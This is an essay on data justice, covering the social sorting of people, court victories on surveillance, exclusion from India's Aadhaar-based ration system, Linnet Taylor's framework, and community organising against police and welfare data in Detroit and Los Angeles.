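The group's launch report, excerpted in The Living Library's *Big Data Is an Economic Justice Issue, Not Just a Privacy Problem*, argued that a few platforms hold so much data about users that new rivals have little to offer advertisers, which makes the platforms' markets more concentrated. Newman thought that people's steady loss of data to these companies was driving much of America's economic inequality. But the report's proposals, as summarised in IAPP's *Making data work for everyone*, included explicit consent and clearer information about how companies profit from data. These are standard privacy remedies, and they don't fit the diagnosis very well, because a platform still has everyone else's data when one person refuses consent.

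### Gandy and the sorting of people

In his 1993 book *The Panoptic Sort*, the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described how organisations sort people by collecting, processing and sharing information about them as citizens, employees and consumers. Organisations use this information to "coordinate and control their access to the goods and services" of modern life, as quoted in Derrick Jensen's *Panoptic Sort*. "Panoptic" refers to a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard in the central tower might be watching. Other writers on surveillance at the time focused mostly on governments, but Gandy wanted to draw attention to companies.

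*Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (Crawford, 2022) explains that the sort involves identification, classification and assessment. A bank that receives a loan application has to link it to a particular person, put her in a category with similar people and decide what someone in that category is worth to the bank. Gandy thought the last two steps could not be separated, writing that "classification always includes an assessment, whether expressed or not." Even if the bank gives a category a neutral name such as "recent movers", it has a reason for wanting to know who belongs to it.

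Social scientists now call this social sorting, and it explains why a privacy complaint can miss the harm. In an Annenberg School for Communication interview about *The Panoptic Sort*, Gandy credited the GDPR with considerable progress. But he said people tend to think of privacy as an individual concern, while many of the threats come from belonging to groups that software has defined and that people don't know they are in. A woman can ask a company for her file, but it is much harder for her to object that the company treats recent movers badly if she has never heard of the category.

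In 2016 Dencik, Hintz and Cable took the idea of sorting from the sociologist David Lyon and the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who had argued that the programmes Snowden exposed were less about individuals than about finding patterns and profiling groups. They didn't cite Gandy, but by 2022 Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero were citing his book as the source for the idea that data systems are "sorting mechanisms".

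Gandy himself was pessimistic. He called the panoptic sort an antidemocratic system that nobody could transform, because control was the only purpose it could serve. The Cardiff researchers, who had set up a Data Justice Lab, faced the question of whether he was right. In May 2018 they hosted a conference with over 200 people, and they published some of the papers the following year. *Introduction to the special issue on Data Justice*, by Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, describes two positions without choosing between them. Some people think that "just data" is close to a contradiction in terms while the society that produces the data is unjust, and that calling for it only makes the present system look respectable. For them, data justice is a way of criticising. Others want to keep data justice as an ideal, because it helps people decide what to change in a particular place.

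The disagreement matters in practice, for example when a council plans to score families for risk. Someone who holds the first view will try to stop the plan and will probably refuse a seat on the committee that designs the system, while someone who holds the second may take the seat and argue for less data and a right of appeal.

In 2022, Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero moved further from the story that most people had taken from Snowden, that surveillance affected everyone equally because the agencies collected data on everyone. They call this an "all-too-comfortable narrative", because the burdens fall mostly on poor and marginalised people. They also borrow Gandy's later worry that sorting people makes it harder for them to organise. People whom an algorithm has put in the same risk group have probably never met, whereas tenants in one building know that they share a landlord.

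### Dencik against individual rights and markets

By 2025 many institutions were using the language of justice, but Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice*, objects that the main European responses to datafication turned it into a matter of individual rights and market solutions.

Her example of individual rights is the GDPR, which she says made data protection the primary frame for concerns about justice. Campaigners adopted the same frame. Digital and human rights organisations dominate the policy debate in Brussels, often at the expense of community groups, and they have tended to focus more on privacy and free expression than on racism and poverty.

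Dencik uses "markets" to refer to several developments. Technology companies wrote their own codes of ethics, which covered the conduct of individual practitioners but did not address the business model, and many later got rid of their ethics teams. Engineers treated fairness as a property of software that they could measure and fix, often by collecting more data. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and requires safeguards accordingly. In her view, these safeguards also benefit the companies, because a product that has passed an assessment is easier to sell and harder to oppose.

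Dencik takes the idea of a rescue from the philosopher Gerald Cohen, who objected to Rawls's view that principles of justice apply mainly to public institutions. Cohen thought they should also govern how people treat each other. Dencik draws on the Marxist tradition for its interest in who exploits whom and its suspicion of rights, which Marxists think are based on a view of people as separate competitors. She also takes from feminist writers, including Fraser and Young, the idea that those who suffer an injustice should help to define it, even if the resulting definition has little to do with data.

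Dencik's most concrete proposal comes from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Viljoen argues that data about one person are useful mainly because they reveal something about others, as with the pooled records of a period-tracking app, and that better consent forms will not change this. She therefore wants democratic institutions to weigh the interests of everyone the data affect. Dencik points to workplaces in Germany and Sweden, where employees have a formal say in company decisions and are better placed to challenge new technology. She adds that many unions now put more effort into organising than into data rights alone.

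Dencik identifies general tendencies from other people's research and doesn't measure them. Like the 2022 article, she says the GDPR requires some form of consent, which makes the regulation look more individualistic than it is.

Collective bodies have their own problems, as Solo's budget meetings did. Dencik doesn't explain how a democratic body should settle a conflict between, for example, tenants who want landlords to share eviction data and tenants who would be denied housing because of it.

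### What the privacy cases won

A privacy lawyer could reply that the specialists whom Dencik criticises won real cases, and that a broader movement might not have done so.

The first win came in February 2015 from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies and had never ruled against them in its 15 years. Privacy International, Liberty, Amnesty International and the Pakistani group Bytes for All had challenged GCHQ's access to the NSA's data. The tribunal held that this access had breached the European Convention on Human Rights until December 2014 because the rules governing it were secret, as Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal* explains. The government had disclosed some of those rules during the case, so the tribunal considered the access lawful from then on, and the sharing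 continued. GCHQ said that the ruling "does not require GCHQ to change what it does", according to Associated Press' *Tribunal says UK spies' Internet surveillance was unlawful* (2015).

A complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, had a much larger effect. He told the Irish data protection regulator that Snowden's revelations showed his data were not safe from the US authorities. The regulator rejected the complaint because in 2000 the European Commission had approved Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American companies promised to protect Europeans' data. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down that approval, pointing out that the scheme bound only the companies that joined it and that American security law overrode it. The court also held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to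 private life (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision*, 2015).

Thousands of companies lost their legal basis for sending data to the United States. The Commission negotiated a replacement, but the court struck that down too in 2020, after a second case involving Schrems. The Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023.

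The 2015 judgment also added momentum to the GDPR. Luxembourg, which then chaired the EU's Council of ministers, said the judgment reinforced the need to adopt the reform quickly, according to Lexgo's *The Commission's US Safe Harbour decision invalidated by the CJEU*. EU legislators adopted it the following April. Snowden's leaks contributed to that momentum but did not prompt the reform, which the Commission had proposed in January 2012, well before them.

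The same court ruled on British practice in October 2020, in another case that Privacy International had brought. British ministers could order phone and internet companies to hand over data on all their users' communications, including the users' locations but not what they said. The agencies needed no court's approval and did not tell the people concerned. The European Court of Human Rights' *Mass surveillance* (2025) recounts that the judges held such indiscriminate transfers went beyond what was strictly necessary, even for national security. The judges relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which stopped applying in Britain less than three months later.

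The longest case ended in May 2021 at the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and still covers Britain. Big Brother Watch and other groups had challenged GCHQ's bulk interception of communications. The judges considered interception more intrusive at each stage, from the first capture of messages, through searches with "selectors" such as an email address, to analysts reading the results and keeping or sharing them. They therefore wanted safeguards at every stage, and *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) identifies three fundamental failings. No independent body authorised the interception, warrant applications didn't have to state the categories of selectors, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

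The court unanimously found that this violated the right to private life, and it also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. It voted 12 to 5 to accept Britain's rules for requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies, according to ROLPlatform's *UK violated human rights by bulk intercepting regime*.

Big Brother Watch, one of the claimants, announced in *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe’s highest human rights court* (2021) that the court had found mass interception unlawful. Watt (2021) concluded nearly the opposite in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance*, arguing that the court had condoned bulk interception against terrorism and serious crime and had merely attached procedural conditions to it. Both are partly right, since the judges condemned the British system as it stood but allowed states to run one with better safeguards. By then Parliament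 had replaced that system with the Investigatory Powers Act, which keeps bulk interception but requires a judicial commissioner to approve the warrants.

Courts have also given encryption some protection. According to a summary by the Ukrainian Judiciary, the European Court of Human Rights found in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) that Russia had violated the right to private life by requiring internet services to store users' messages and give the authorities the means to decode them. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling is likely to matter more to other governments considering similar laws.

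These results weaken Dencik's complaint about individualism. The right to privacy belongs to individuals, but most of the claimants were organisations, and the judges examined whole systems. Schrems's complaint about his own account ended an arrangement that applied across Europe. A campaign for collective control of data would have struggled to find a court that could hear it.

Her complaint about scope is more convincing. None of these judgments concerned housing, wages, benefits or undercover policing, which was the form of surveillance the 2015 interviewees knew best. But campaigners can use both approaches. Dencik's own examples include SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a coalition of groups defeated in court on human rights grounds.

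## Aadhaar and the choice between being counted and being left alone

The campaigners in the British study worried that the state knew too much about them, but many poor people in India have struggled to prove to the state who they are. Someone with no birth certificate or fixed address may be unable to claim the food she is entitled to. The Indian government created Aadhaar, a national identity number, so that people could prove their identity with their fingerprints or iris scans. Singh (2019) dates the project to 2009, when the government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). The authority issued the first number in September 2010, in the village of Tembhli in Maharashtra, and had enrolled 1.2 billion people by 2018.

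### From the enrolment centre to the ration shop

To enrol, a resident gives her name, date of birth, gender and address. An operator photographs her face and scans her ten fingerprints and both irises. UIDAI compares the scans with those already in its database to check that she hasn't enrolled before. It then gives her a 12-digit number, but its record of her doesn't show whether she is poor.

State governments keep that information in separate lists of ration cards. A card entitles a household to cheap or free grain from a licensed shop under the Public Distribution System, and most eligible households get 5 kilograms per person a month. With paper cards, a dealer could sell grain on the open market and write in the ledger that it had gone to card holders, some of whom did not exist.

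To remove the invented customers, officials attach each family member's Aadhaar number to the ration card, which they call seeding. At the shop, the dealer enters the card number in a handheld machine, and someone from the household puts a finger on the scanner. The machine sends the print and that person's Aadhaar number to UIDAI, whose computers compare the print with those stored under that number and return a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the dealer weighs out the grain and the machine records the sale. According to government figures in Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*, 99.7% of ration cards now have Aadhaar numbers attached and 99.8% of shops have the machines.

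The check fails if the phone network is down, if an official attached the wrong Aadhaar number to the card, or if the scanner can't read the finger. Age and manual labour wear fingerprints away, so bricklayers and elderly widows have more trouble than office workers. A relative on the same card can try instead, but a widow who lives alone has nobody to send. She can come back another day or rely on whatever fallback local officials allow.

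Fallbacks for failed scans vary by district, and officials were still adding them in 2026. In June one district's food department put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops for people whose fingerprints didn't scan, Punjabi Jagran reported. Anyone who had received an artificial lens since enrolling had to update their Aadhaar record first. In October Kushinagar district, in Uttar Pradesh, began to let older card holders whose scans failed use a code sent to their phones, according to Jagran, which only helps those who have a phone.

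Ration card holders also have to verify their identity again from time to time. Star of Mysore's *Ration card e-KYC* (2026) describes people in the Karnataka city of Mysuru queuing at an Aadhaar centre from 7 a.m. in September 2026 because every card holder had to do this by the end of the month. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that the national government planned to disable those cards and gave the households three months to reactivate them through the same electronic check.

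### What fingerprint checks did in Jharkhand

The best evidence on who loses comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that introduced the fingerprint checks in stages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used the staged introduction to run a randomised trial in an area where 15 million people received rations. A lottery assigned 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the checks early and the other 45 to get them later. The economists asked households in both groups what they had received and compared the answers with the state's records of the grain it had sent out. The difference is leakage, meaning grain that disappeared on the way.

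On their own, the fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage. They made collecting rations slightly more trouble for the average household, and households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, puts the increase in exclusion at 2.4%, mostly among those same households. If that rate held for all 15 million people, about 360,000 would have been excluded.

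A likely reason for the lack of savings is that a fingerprint check confirms who is collecting the rice but not how much they receive, so a dealer can still steal by handing over four kilos and recording five.

In July 2017 the state started to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, which the economists call reconciliation. If a shop had received 5,000 kilos and its machine showed sales of 4,500, officials would assume that 500 kilos were still on the shelf and send that much less the next month. The shop would then run short, whether the dealer had sold the 500 kilos illegally or had given them to families whose scans failed and noted it on paper. Leakage fell sharply and the state spent much less on grain, but between a fifth and a third of the reduction was food that households stopped receiving.

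Whether the policy was worth it depends on how one weighs poor households' losses against the theft it prevented. If a quarter of the reduction came from these households' food, they lost one rupee for every three that the policy kept from thieves. The state soon dropped the policy.

Economists disagreed about how to interpret the trial. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi objected that Muralidharan and his co-authors had summarised their own findings misleadingly, because the savings came from the brief period of reconciliation and not from the fingerprint checks. Muralidharan and his co-authors agreed that they should have separated the two, and that the checks alone had brought no gain. They still trusted the evidence on reconciliation just as much. I would trust it less, since the state imposed reconciliation everywhere at once and left no unaffected group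 for comparison. In November 2020 Drèze and colleagues stood by their conclusion from earlier fieldwork that compulsory fingerprint checks had caused "pain without gain".

In an earlier randomised trial in Andhra Pradesh, however, the same three economists found that biometric payment cards sped up wage and pension payments and reduced corruption without shutting people out. Officials there did not make the cards an absolute condition of payment. This suggests that much of the harm in Jharkhand came from the rule that a household without a match should get nothing.

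The average loss in the trial also doesn't show the worst cases. In *Aadhaar*, Khera (2019) attributes more than twenty deaths in Jharkhand to people being refused rations after Aadhaar-related failures. One was an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017. Her mother said the family had lost its rations because its card wasn't linked to Aadhaar, while officials blamed malaria for the death. Khera's count is uncertain because it is very hard for outsiders to establish what killed a malnourished child. But the families' accounts of losing their rations fit the trial's findings. When the three economists later traced ration cards that Jharkhand had deleted, they found that most belonged to real households.

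### Why Taylor drew on two fields

Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data ethics and law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, built a theory of data justice around this kind of problem. She traces the theory to a tension between development studies, the field she trained in, and surveillance studies in the interview *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019).

From about 2005, mobile phones spread through poorer countries, and people there began to leave records of their movements, payments and calls. Many of these people had no registered birth, land title or bank account, and politicians seldom heard from them. Development researchers were enthusiastic about the new records because officials who could see where people were poor might do something about it. Surveillance researchers had long warned that this sort of knowledge gives the powerful a chance to manipulate and exploit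 the people they can see. But they had worked mainly in rich countries, so the two groups rarely talked to each other.

Taylor thinks both were right. She says the poor need to be counted better, and that counting them is surveillance, which usually ends up serving control even though it doesn't have to. She also warns that people who object to what the NSA does with their data in the name of protecting them should be careful about recommending the same thing for people in poverty.

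She is equally cautious about how well the new data represent people. Researchers have claimed to detect poverty from purchases of phone credit, and gender from patterns of phone use. These are proxies, and a government that acts on them needs to know how often they are wrong. She adds that when software identifies undocumented workers from their phone records, the consequences for those workers are seldom good.

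### The three pillars

In 2017 Taylor defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. She based it on three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. Each combines a freedom to do something with a freedom from something.

Visibility includes the freedom to be seen when that brings representation or help, and the freedom to stay out of sight. Taylor's 2019 article for computer scientists, also called *Global Data Justice*, says people should know when they are visible and be able to withdraw to avoid exploitation. A family that wants rations needs the state to know it exists. Kovacs (2020), in *When our bodies become data, where does that leave us?*, describes people who need to stay out of sight. Many of the trans people one activist works with in north-eastern India do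 sex work and take payment through the digital wallet Paytm. Linking the wallet to Aadhaar ties those payments to their official identity.

Engagement with technology means being free to adopt a system and share in its benefits, and free to do without it. Taylor argues that a school or the police shouldn't be able to insist on WhatsApp, because a citizen can't choose another police force and the company will keep the data. Aadhaar is harder to refuse than an app. Krishna's *Aadhaar-Led Identification and Datafication Among Informal Workers in South India* describes how closely the ID system has become tied to the everyday lives of cab drivers and domestic workers who also use online recruitment sites and gig-work apps.

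The last pillar divides less neatly into taking part and refusing. Data Smart Schools' *What is ‘data justice’?* (2019) quotes Taylor as saying that people need "to be protected from and to challenge data-driven discrimination". People take an active role when they challenge discrimination, but Taylor does not want to leave this to them, because ordinary people cannot follow what happens to their data. She thinks governments, which can regulate, should prevent discrimination before anyone complains. A scanner that works less well on a labourer's hands than on a clerk's discriminates in effect, although no official intended it.

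Data protection law mostly supports the option to refuse in each of these pairs, by limiting what others may do with a person's data. Taylor's framework gives equal weight to people the system leaves out. The widow whose fingerprint the scanner can't read has accepted being visible and using the technology, giving up her privacy, but she still has no rice.

### Privacy becomes a right

The legal case against Aadhaar began in 2012, when K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, petitioned the Supreme Court on privacy grounds. The government's lawyers replied that India's constitution doesn't mention privacy and that the court had denied it constitutional protection in judgments of 1954 and 1962. Nine judges considered that question separately from the rest of the case, and in August 2017 they held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, as part of the right to life and personal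 liberty.

Justice D.Y. Chandrachud's leading opinion held that any state intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. The government had argued that privacy matters mainly to the better off and should give way to the welfare of the poor. Chandrachud answered that people in power had often excused terrible abuses by claiming that the poor care only about economic well-being. His answer is very close to Taylor's point about a double standard.

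In September 2018 five judges applied the new right to Aadhaar itself. Four of them upheld its use for welfare. They accepted that the state had a legitimate aim in getting subsidies to the right people, that a unique number served the aim, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. In the final balance they set the intrusion, which they thought small, against the dignity of people who depend on the state for food. But they removed or limited many other uses:

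- Companies could no longer demand Aadhaar checks on the strength of a contract.
- Banks and phone companies could not require customers to link their accounts or SIM cards.
- UIDAI could keep records of identity checks for six months, where its rules had allowed five years.
- Schools could not make Aadhaar a condition of admission, and officials could not refuse a child a benefit for lack of a number.

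In her article for computer scientists, Taylor writes that this judgment "epitomizes the problem of global data justice", because a database that helps poor people claim what they are owed also exposes them to companies that want to profit from their records. She reads the court as barring the companies but finding it more unfair to leave people unregistered, and so cheated of their benefits, than to let others make money from their data. That is a fair summary of the majority's decision. In the interview, though, she quotes a warning about linking biometric data to SIM cards as the court's opinion, when it comes from Chandrachud's dissent. The majority reached the same result on SIM cards but was much less worried about the system as a whole.

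The limit on business has since loosened. Parliament amended the law in 2019 so that banks and phone companies could accept Aadhaar from customers who volunteer it, and in January 2025 the government opened identity checks to more private firms, subject to official approval. If a company makes the alternative slow or awkward, customers may feel they have little choice.

### The failed match in court

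The petitioners also told the court about people whom the checks had excluded. UIDAI claimed its biometrics were 99.76% accurate, and the majority reasoned that scrapping the project would hurt the 99.76%. This argument is weak because people had collected rations with paper cards before Aadhaar and could have gone on doing so. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how many people leave a shop without grain, which also depends on the network, the dealer and the linking of Aadhaar numbers to ration cards. The Jharkhand trial, published after the judgment, found an increase in exclusion ten times as large as the 0.24% that UIDAI's figure implies, although the two numbers measure different things.

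The majority recorded the government's assurance that nobody would lose a benefit because a match had failed, and said that the regulations should provide other ways to prove identity. But an assurance given in Delhi doesn't tell a dealer what to do when a customer's match fails. The social justice ministry was still issuing rules on the subject in October 2026. According to Amar Ujala, its notification of 14 October lets people claim benefits with other documents if they don't have Aadhaar or their biometrics fail. The documents include voter cards and ration cards. Patrika presented the change as a major relief for the public.

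Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. The government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of Parliament can't block, and he considered this a fraud on the constitution. He also found that the state had not shown why less intrusive ways of identifying people would fail. He thought no failure rate in providing welfare was acceptable, because a constitutional right should not depend on whether a machine works. In 2021 the court refused to reconsider the judgment, and Chandrachud dissented again.

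His view would have protected the widow, but taken literally it is too strict, because paper systems fail people too, and Jharkhand's dealers were stealing grain before the scanners arrived. It is better to ask what happens to people after a failure. A court can require a fallback for them without abolishing the system.

### What the data protection act adds

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The government published the rules in November 2025 and began bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties, took effect at once. Most of the duties on organisations begin only in May 2027, so the Act was no help with most of what happened in ration shops in 2026.

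India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will not help benefit claimants very much. The state may use people's data to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for fresh consent if they agreed to a similar use before, or if the data come from an official register that the government has designated. The rights to see and correct one's data apply where the use rests on consent, so it is unclear whether a ration card holder has them. The government can also exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The GDPR gives a benefit claimant in a European city firmer rights, although the city doesn't need her consent either.

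One duty that could matter at the shop requires an organisation to keep data accurate and complete if it is likely to use them in a decision about somebody. That should cover an official who attaches the wrong Aadhaar number to a card. It doesn't cover a worn fingertip, because the stored print accurately records the finger as it used to be. The Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but the money goes to the government, not to the person who missed a month's grain.

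The Act may make exclusion harder to detect because, since November 2025, it has given officials wider grounds to withhold personal information under the Right to Information Act. Campaigners use lists of ration card holders and sales to find families whom officials have struck off. India's food security law still requires ration records to be open to the public, so access depends largely on which law officials choose to follow.

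That food law, the National Food Security Act of 2013, comes closest to a remedy for a missed ration. If the state doesn't supply the grain, it owes the person a cash allowance. To collect it, she has to show that she came to the shop and left without her grain. But if the machine recorded no sale, her record looks the same as that of someone who never came. Requiring a printed slip for every failed scan would give her proof and cost almost nothing.

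Privacy law was therefore most effective against the uses of Aadhaar that had least to do with food. It gave the judges a reason to stop a phone company from demanding a fingerprint, because taking the fingerprint was itself the intrusion. A hungry household is harmed when it is refused food, and a more private system could refuse it just as easily. The judges could consider that harm only at the balancing stage of the proportionality test, where the majority weighed the people the checks excluded against the far larger number they served.

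### When should visibility win?

Taylor's pillars cover the missed ration, but they don't show how to decide when they conflict. A state might say that it cannot feed people it cannot identify, and that anyone who opts out makes fraud easier for dealers. The visibility pillar supports both the state's wish to count people and their wish to opt out. In *Global Data Justice*, Taylor and Mukiri-Smith ask whether to make everyone visible in order to understand their needs, or protect them and risk that they go "uncounted and unheard", but offer no rule for deciding. In the interview, Taylor says many such questions have no good answers yet, including how to balance privacy against food and shelter.

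She sees this as a reason for more research. Her project is to ask people in different countries what they want from data and where they think its governance has failed, and then to look for common ground through public debate. She takes this approach from Sen, who left his list of capabilities open for similar reasons. The approach might eventually produce good principles, but a food department has to decide now what dealers should do when a scan fails.

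A lawyer could fairly say that proportionality is more useful, because it puts the questions in order and ends in a decision that officials have to obey. But a test of that kind doesn't settle how much weight each interest should get either. Chandrachud and the majority applied much the same test to the same system and reached opposite conclusions, because they differed over how much weight to give the hunger of a small percentage of people.

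*Between surveillance and recognition* points out that aid recipients often don't experience as surveillance what critical scholars describe that way. Many people in a ration queue would give their fingerprints for a reliable supply of rice. But Taylor and Mukiri-Smith's main example is of people who distrusted registration. Myanmar has forced the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, to take identity cards that class them as non-citizens. When the UN's refugee agency offered biometric cards to Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, the refugees saw the same thing happening again and feared that the cards would make it easier to send them back. Their activists wanted control over what the database contained rather than invisibility.

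A workable rule for rations is that whoever insists on the identity check should bear the consequences when it fails. The dealer would hand over the grain, record the failure and take another form of identification, and inspectors would look into shops that report unusually many failures. Some dealers would abuse this. But the fingerprint requirement on its own saved Jharkhand nothing, so the state would have lost little by giving people their grain while it sorted out their records. The rule helps less with the trans sex workers and their digital wallets, because their trouble starts when the match succeeds.

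## Community organising against police and welfare data in Detroit and Los Angeles

Unlike the widow at the ration shop, who went hungry because a machine failed to recognise her, many people in poor American neighbourhoods face problems because officials, landlords and employers can identify them from old records of arrests, debts and benefit claims. Community groups in Detroit and Los Angeles were organising around such problems while academics were still settling on the phrase "data justice", and the groups gave it their own meaning.

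*Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) argues that the practice of data justice mostly came before the academic idea, and that scholars have been catching up. Its examples go back to 1998, when the Progressive Technology Project began helping activists of colour gain access to technology. Calling that work data justice is partly hindsight, since its founders did not have the term. Detroit is a better example because the same people moved from working on technology in general to working on data.

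### Detroit's principles

The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition began in 2009 as a network of people and organisations who regard communication as a human right, according to InterAccess' *Detroit Digital Justice Coalition (DDJC)*. It runs community fairs called DiscoTechs, short for "Discovering Technology", where residents try out digital tools and learn about their rights. Members developed a set of principles by interviewing one another, and these were circulating by 2012. In *Adventures in Digital Justice Detroit Edition*, Eubanks (2012) admired the principles for going beyond the two usual topics of technology policy, internet access and consumer privacy.

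New America's *Digital Justice Principles* (2013) reprints them under four headings:

- **Access:** everyone should be able to make media as well as consume it, and to get emergency information.
- **Participation:** people whom media and technology have excluded or attacked come first, and they should help decide what communications infrastructure their city builds.
- **Common ownership:** tools and knowledge should be free to share, and co-operatives or the city itself may own the networks.
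- **Healthy communities:** residents should use technology to investigate local problems, teach, protect the environment and support small businesses.

The principles concern who owns and shapes technology and don't mention data or privacy, so they offered little to someone who had lost a job because of a database. GISWatch's *Points on digital justice* raises other objections, for example that the principles describe independent artists as entrepreneurs and overlook communities harmed by mining for device components. But the principle of participation gave the coalition a way to approach data when Detroit put its records online.

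### Which records should be public?

Detroit opened its Open Data Portal in 2015. The coalition and a partner group, the Detroit Community Technology Project, surveyed residents and ran focus groups about which datasets could help or hurt them.

In the survey, people placed each kind of data on a scale from "share widely" to "should not even be collected". They wanted the city to publish complaints of police brutality, unedited footage from police cars and the mayor's travel budget. They thought nobody should collect or share lists of the food people buy with SNAP, the federal food benefit. They supported publishing the number of utility shut-offs on each block, but were undecided about shut-offs at each address. Half said a government agency had asked for personal information they weren't comfortable giving, and 37% said an agency had collected or shared their information without consent.

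Those percentages probably don't describe Detroit as a whole, because the survey reached people who already took an interest. Nearly 80% of respondents had heard of the portal, and about half of those had first heard of it through the coalition or related events.

The focus groups show how a harmless-looking dataset can hurt someone. A resident's broken-down car could be listed as abandoned on Detroit's app for reporting potholes and other street problems, and the owner would then be fined and have the car towed. Metal scrappers could use the same list to find vehicles to strip. A crime map that counts incidents without weighting them by severity makes a cluster of noise complaints look worse than one assault. The city also published crimes at a randomised location within the block, but in nearly empty parts of Detroit that may not hide the victim's identity. Residents saw in land ownership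 data what Raman had found in Bangalore. Neighbours could use it to look up who owned a derelict house, while developers could use it to buy up whole tracts faster.

The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition's *Guidelines for Equitable Open Data in Detroit* asked the city to let outside auditors test its anonymisation and to stop keeping personal information from people who apply for services. It also asked the city to explain its terms, because residents could not tell what counted as "blight" when the city fined people for it. In other areas it called for more openness, since freedom of information law did not cover the contractors and semi-public bodies that ran some of the services residents cared about most. Of more than 30 suggestions for new datasets, the city had approved one.

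These guidelines are easier to act on than Heeks's manifesto because they are addressed to a named city department, which can accept or reject each one.

### Records that follow people

Some of the same organisers then joined Our Data Bodies, a project that studied how data collection affects people's ability to meet basic needs. *Reclaiming our data* (Petty, Saba and colleagues, 2018) reports on nearly 135 in-depth interviews over three years with residents of the most marginalised neighbourhoods of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles.

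Gangadharan quotes three people in *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*. A Charlotte resident whom the researchers call Jill pleaded guilty to writing bad cheques in 2003. Almost 15 years later, she said, employers still held it against her, and all her jobs had been temporary or contract work. In Detroit, a resident called Bebop had been through foreclosure, bankruptcy and utility shut-offs, all of it "out there for everybody to see". Mika, who lived in public housing in Los Angeles, described an annual review at which tenants have to "reassure them that you are poor" to keep their homes.

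Petty and colleagues conclude that people have to trade their data for necessities, and that the data stay with them even when the record is wrong or describes something they have long since overcome. The residents connected data collection with insecure housing, lost jobs, policing and denied benefits.

Interviews are good evidence of how this feels and what people do to avoid it, but weaker evidence of cause, because people rejected by a landlord seldom learn which record led to the decision. The researchers also say that data stay with these residents far longer than with more advantaged people, which is plausible, but interviews in poor neighbourhoods can't establish it without a comparison group.

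The interviewees wanted privacy but also wanted to be seen and heard "as whole human beings". Taylor's pillars contain the same tension, although she reached it by combining two academic fields. The project turned the interviews into the *Digital Defense Playbook*, a set of workshop exercises and tip sheets for dealing with agencies that demand data. According to Allied Media Projects, the playbook's central theme, "Power Not Paranoia", grew out of work that Mariella Saba, the project's Los Angeles member, was doing with a group that campaigned against the city's police.

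### Points and zones in Los Angeles

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), is based in Skid Row, a downtown district where many homeless people live. The British campaigners of 2015 saw surveillance as someone else's issue, but this coalition was formed to oppose it. The coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* dates the group's founding to 2011, as a campaign against a programme that let police open secret files on people for things like taking photographs in public.

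In the same year, the police started Operation LASER, whose creators compared it to a surgeon removing tumours. One part ranked people by points that analysts gave them for arrests, gang affiliation, being on probation or parole, and recent contacts with police, according to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019). Each of the department's 21 areas then listed its top 12 "chronic offenders", and officers tracked and interviewed them. Another part marked out zones where officers went on missions to stop people who fitted a crime trend. The department also used PredPol, software that academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed with the police to forecast where crimes would happen.

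The points system could reinforce itself, because contact with the police raised a person's score and a high score gave officers a reason to make contact again. Forecasts about places can have the same effect. If two districts each have 100 offences a month but the police record 40 in one and 20 in the other, software that learns from those records will treat the first as twice as dangerous, and the extra patrols sent there will find still more offences. The effect is weaker if the software uses only victims' reports of crimes such as burglary, because patrols don't generate those reports.

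In May 2018 the coalition published a critical report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, and asked the department's inspector general to do his own review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. Opponents crowded a hearing of the civilian Police Commission that summer, and the commissioners ordered the review. The police dropped the chronic offender lists in August, before the review was finished.

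*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), published in March by the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general, Mark Smith, found that training was "informal" and that divisions had adapted the programmes "for their own use", so people in different parts of the city faced different practices. Courthouse News adds that the chronic offender database included people who had had little or no contact with officers. After eight years, nobody could measure PredPol's effect on crime.

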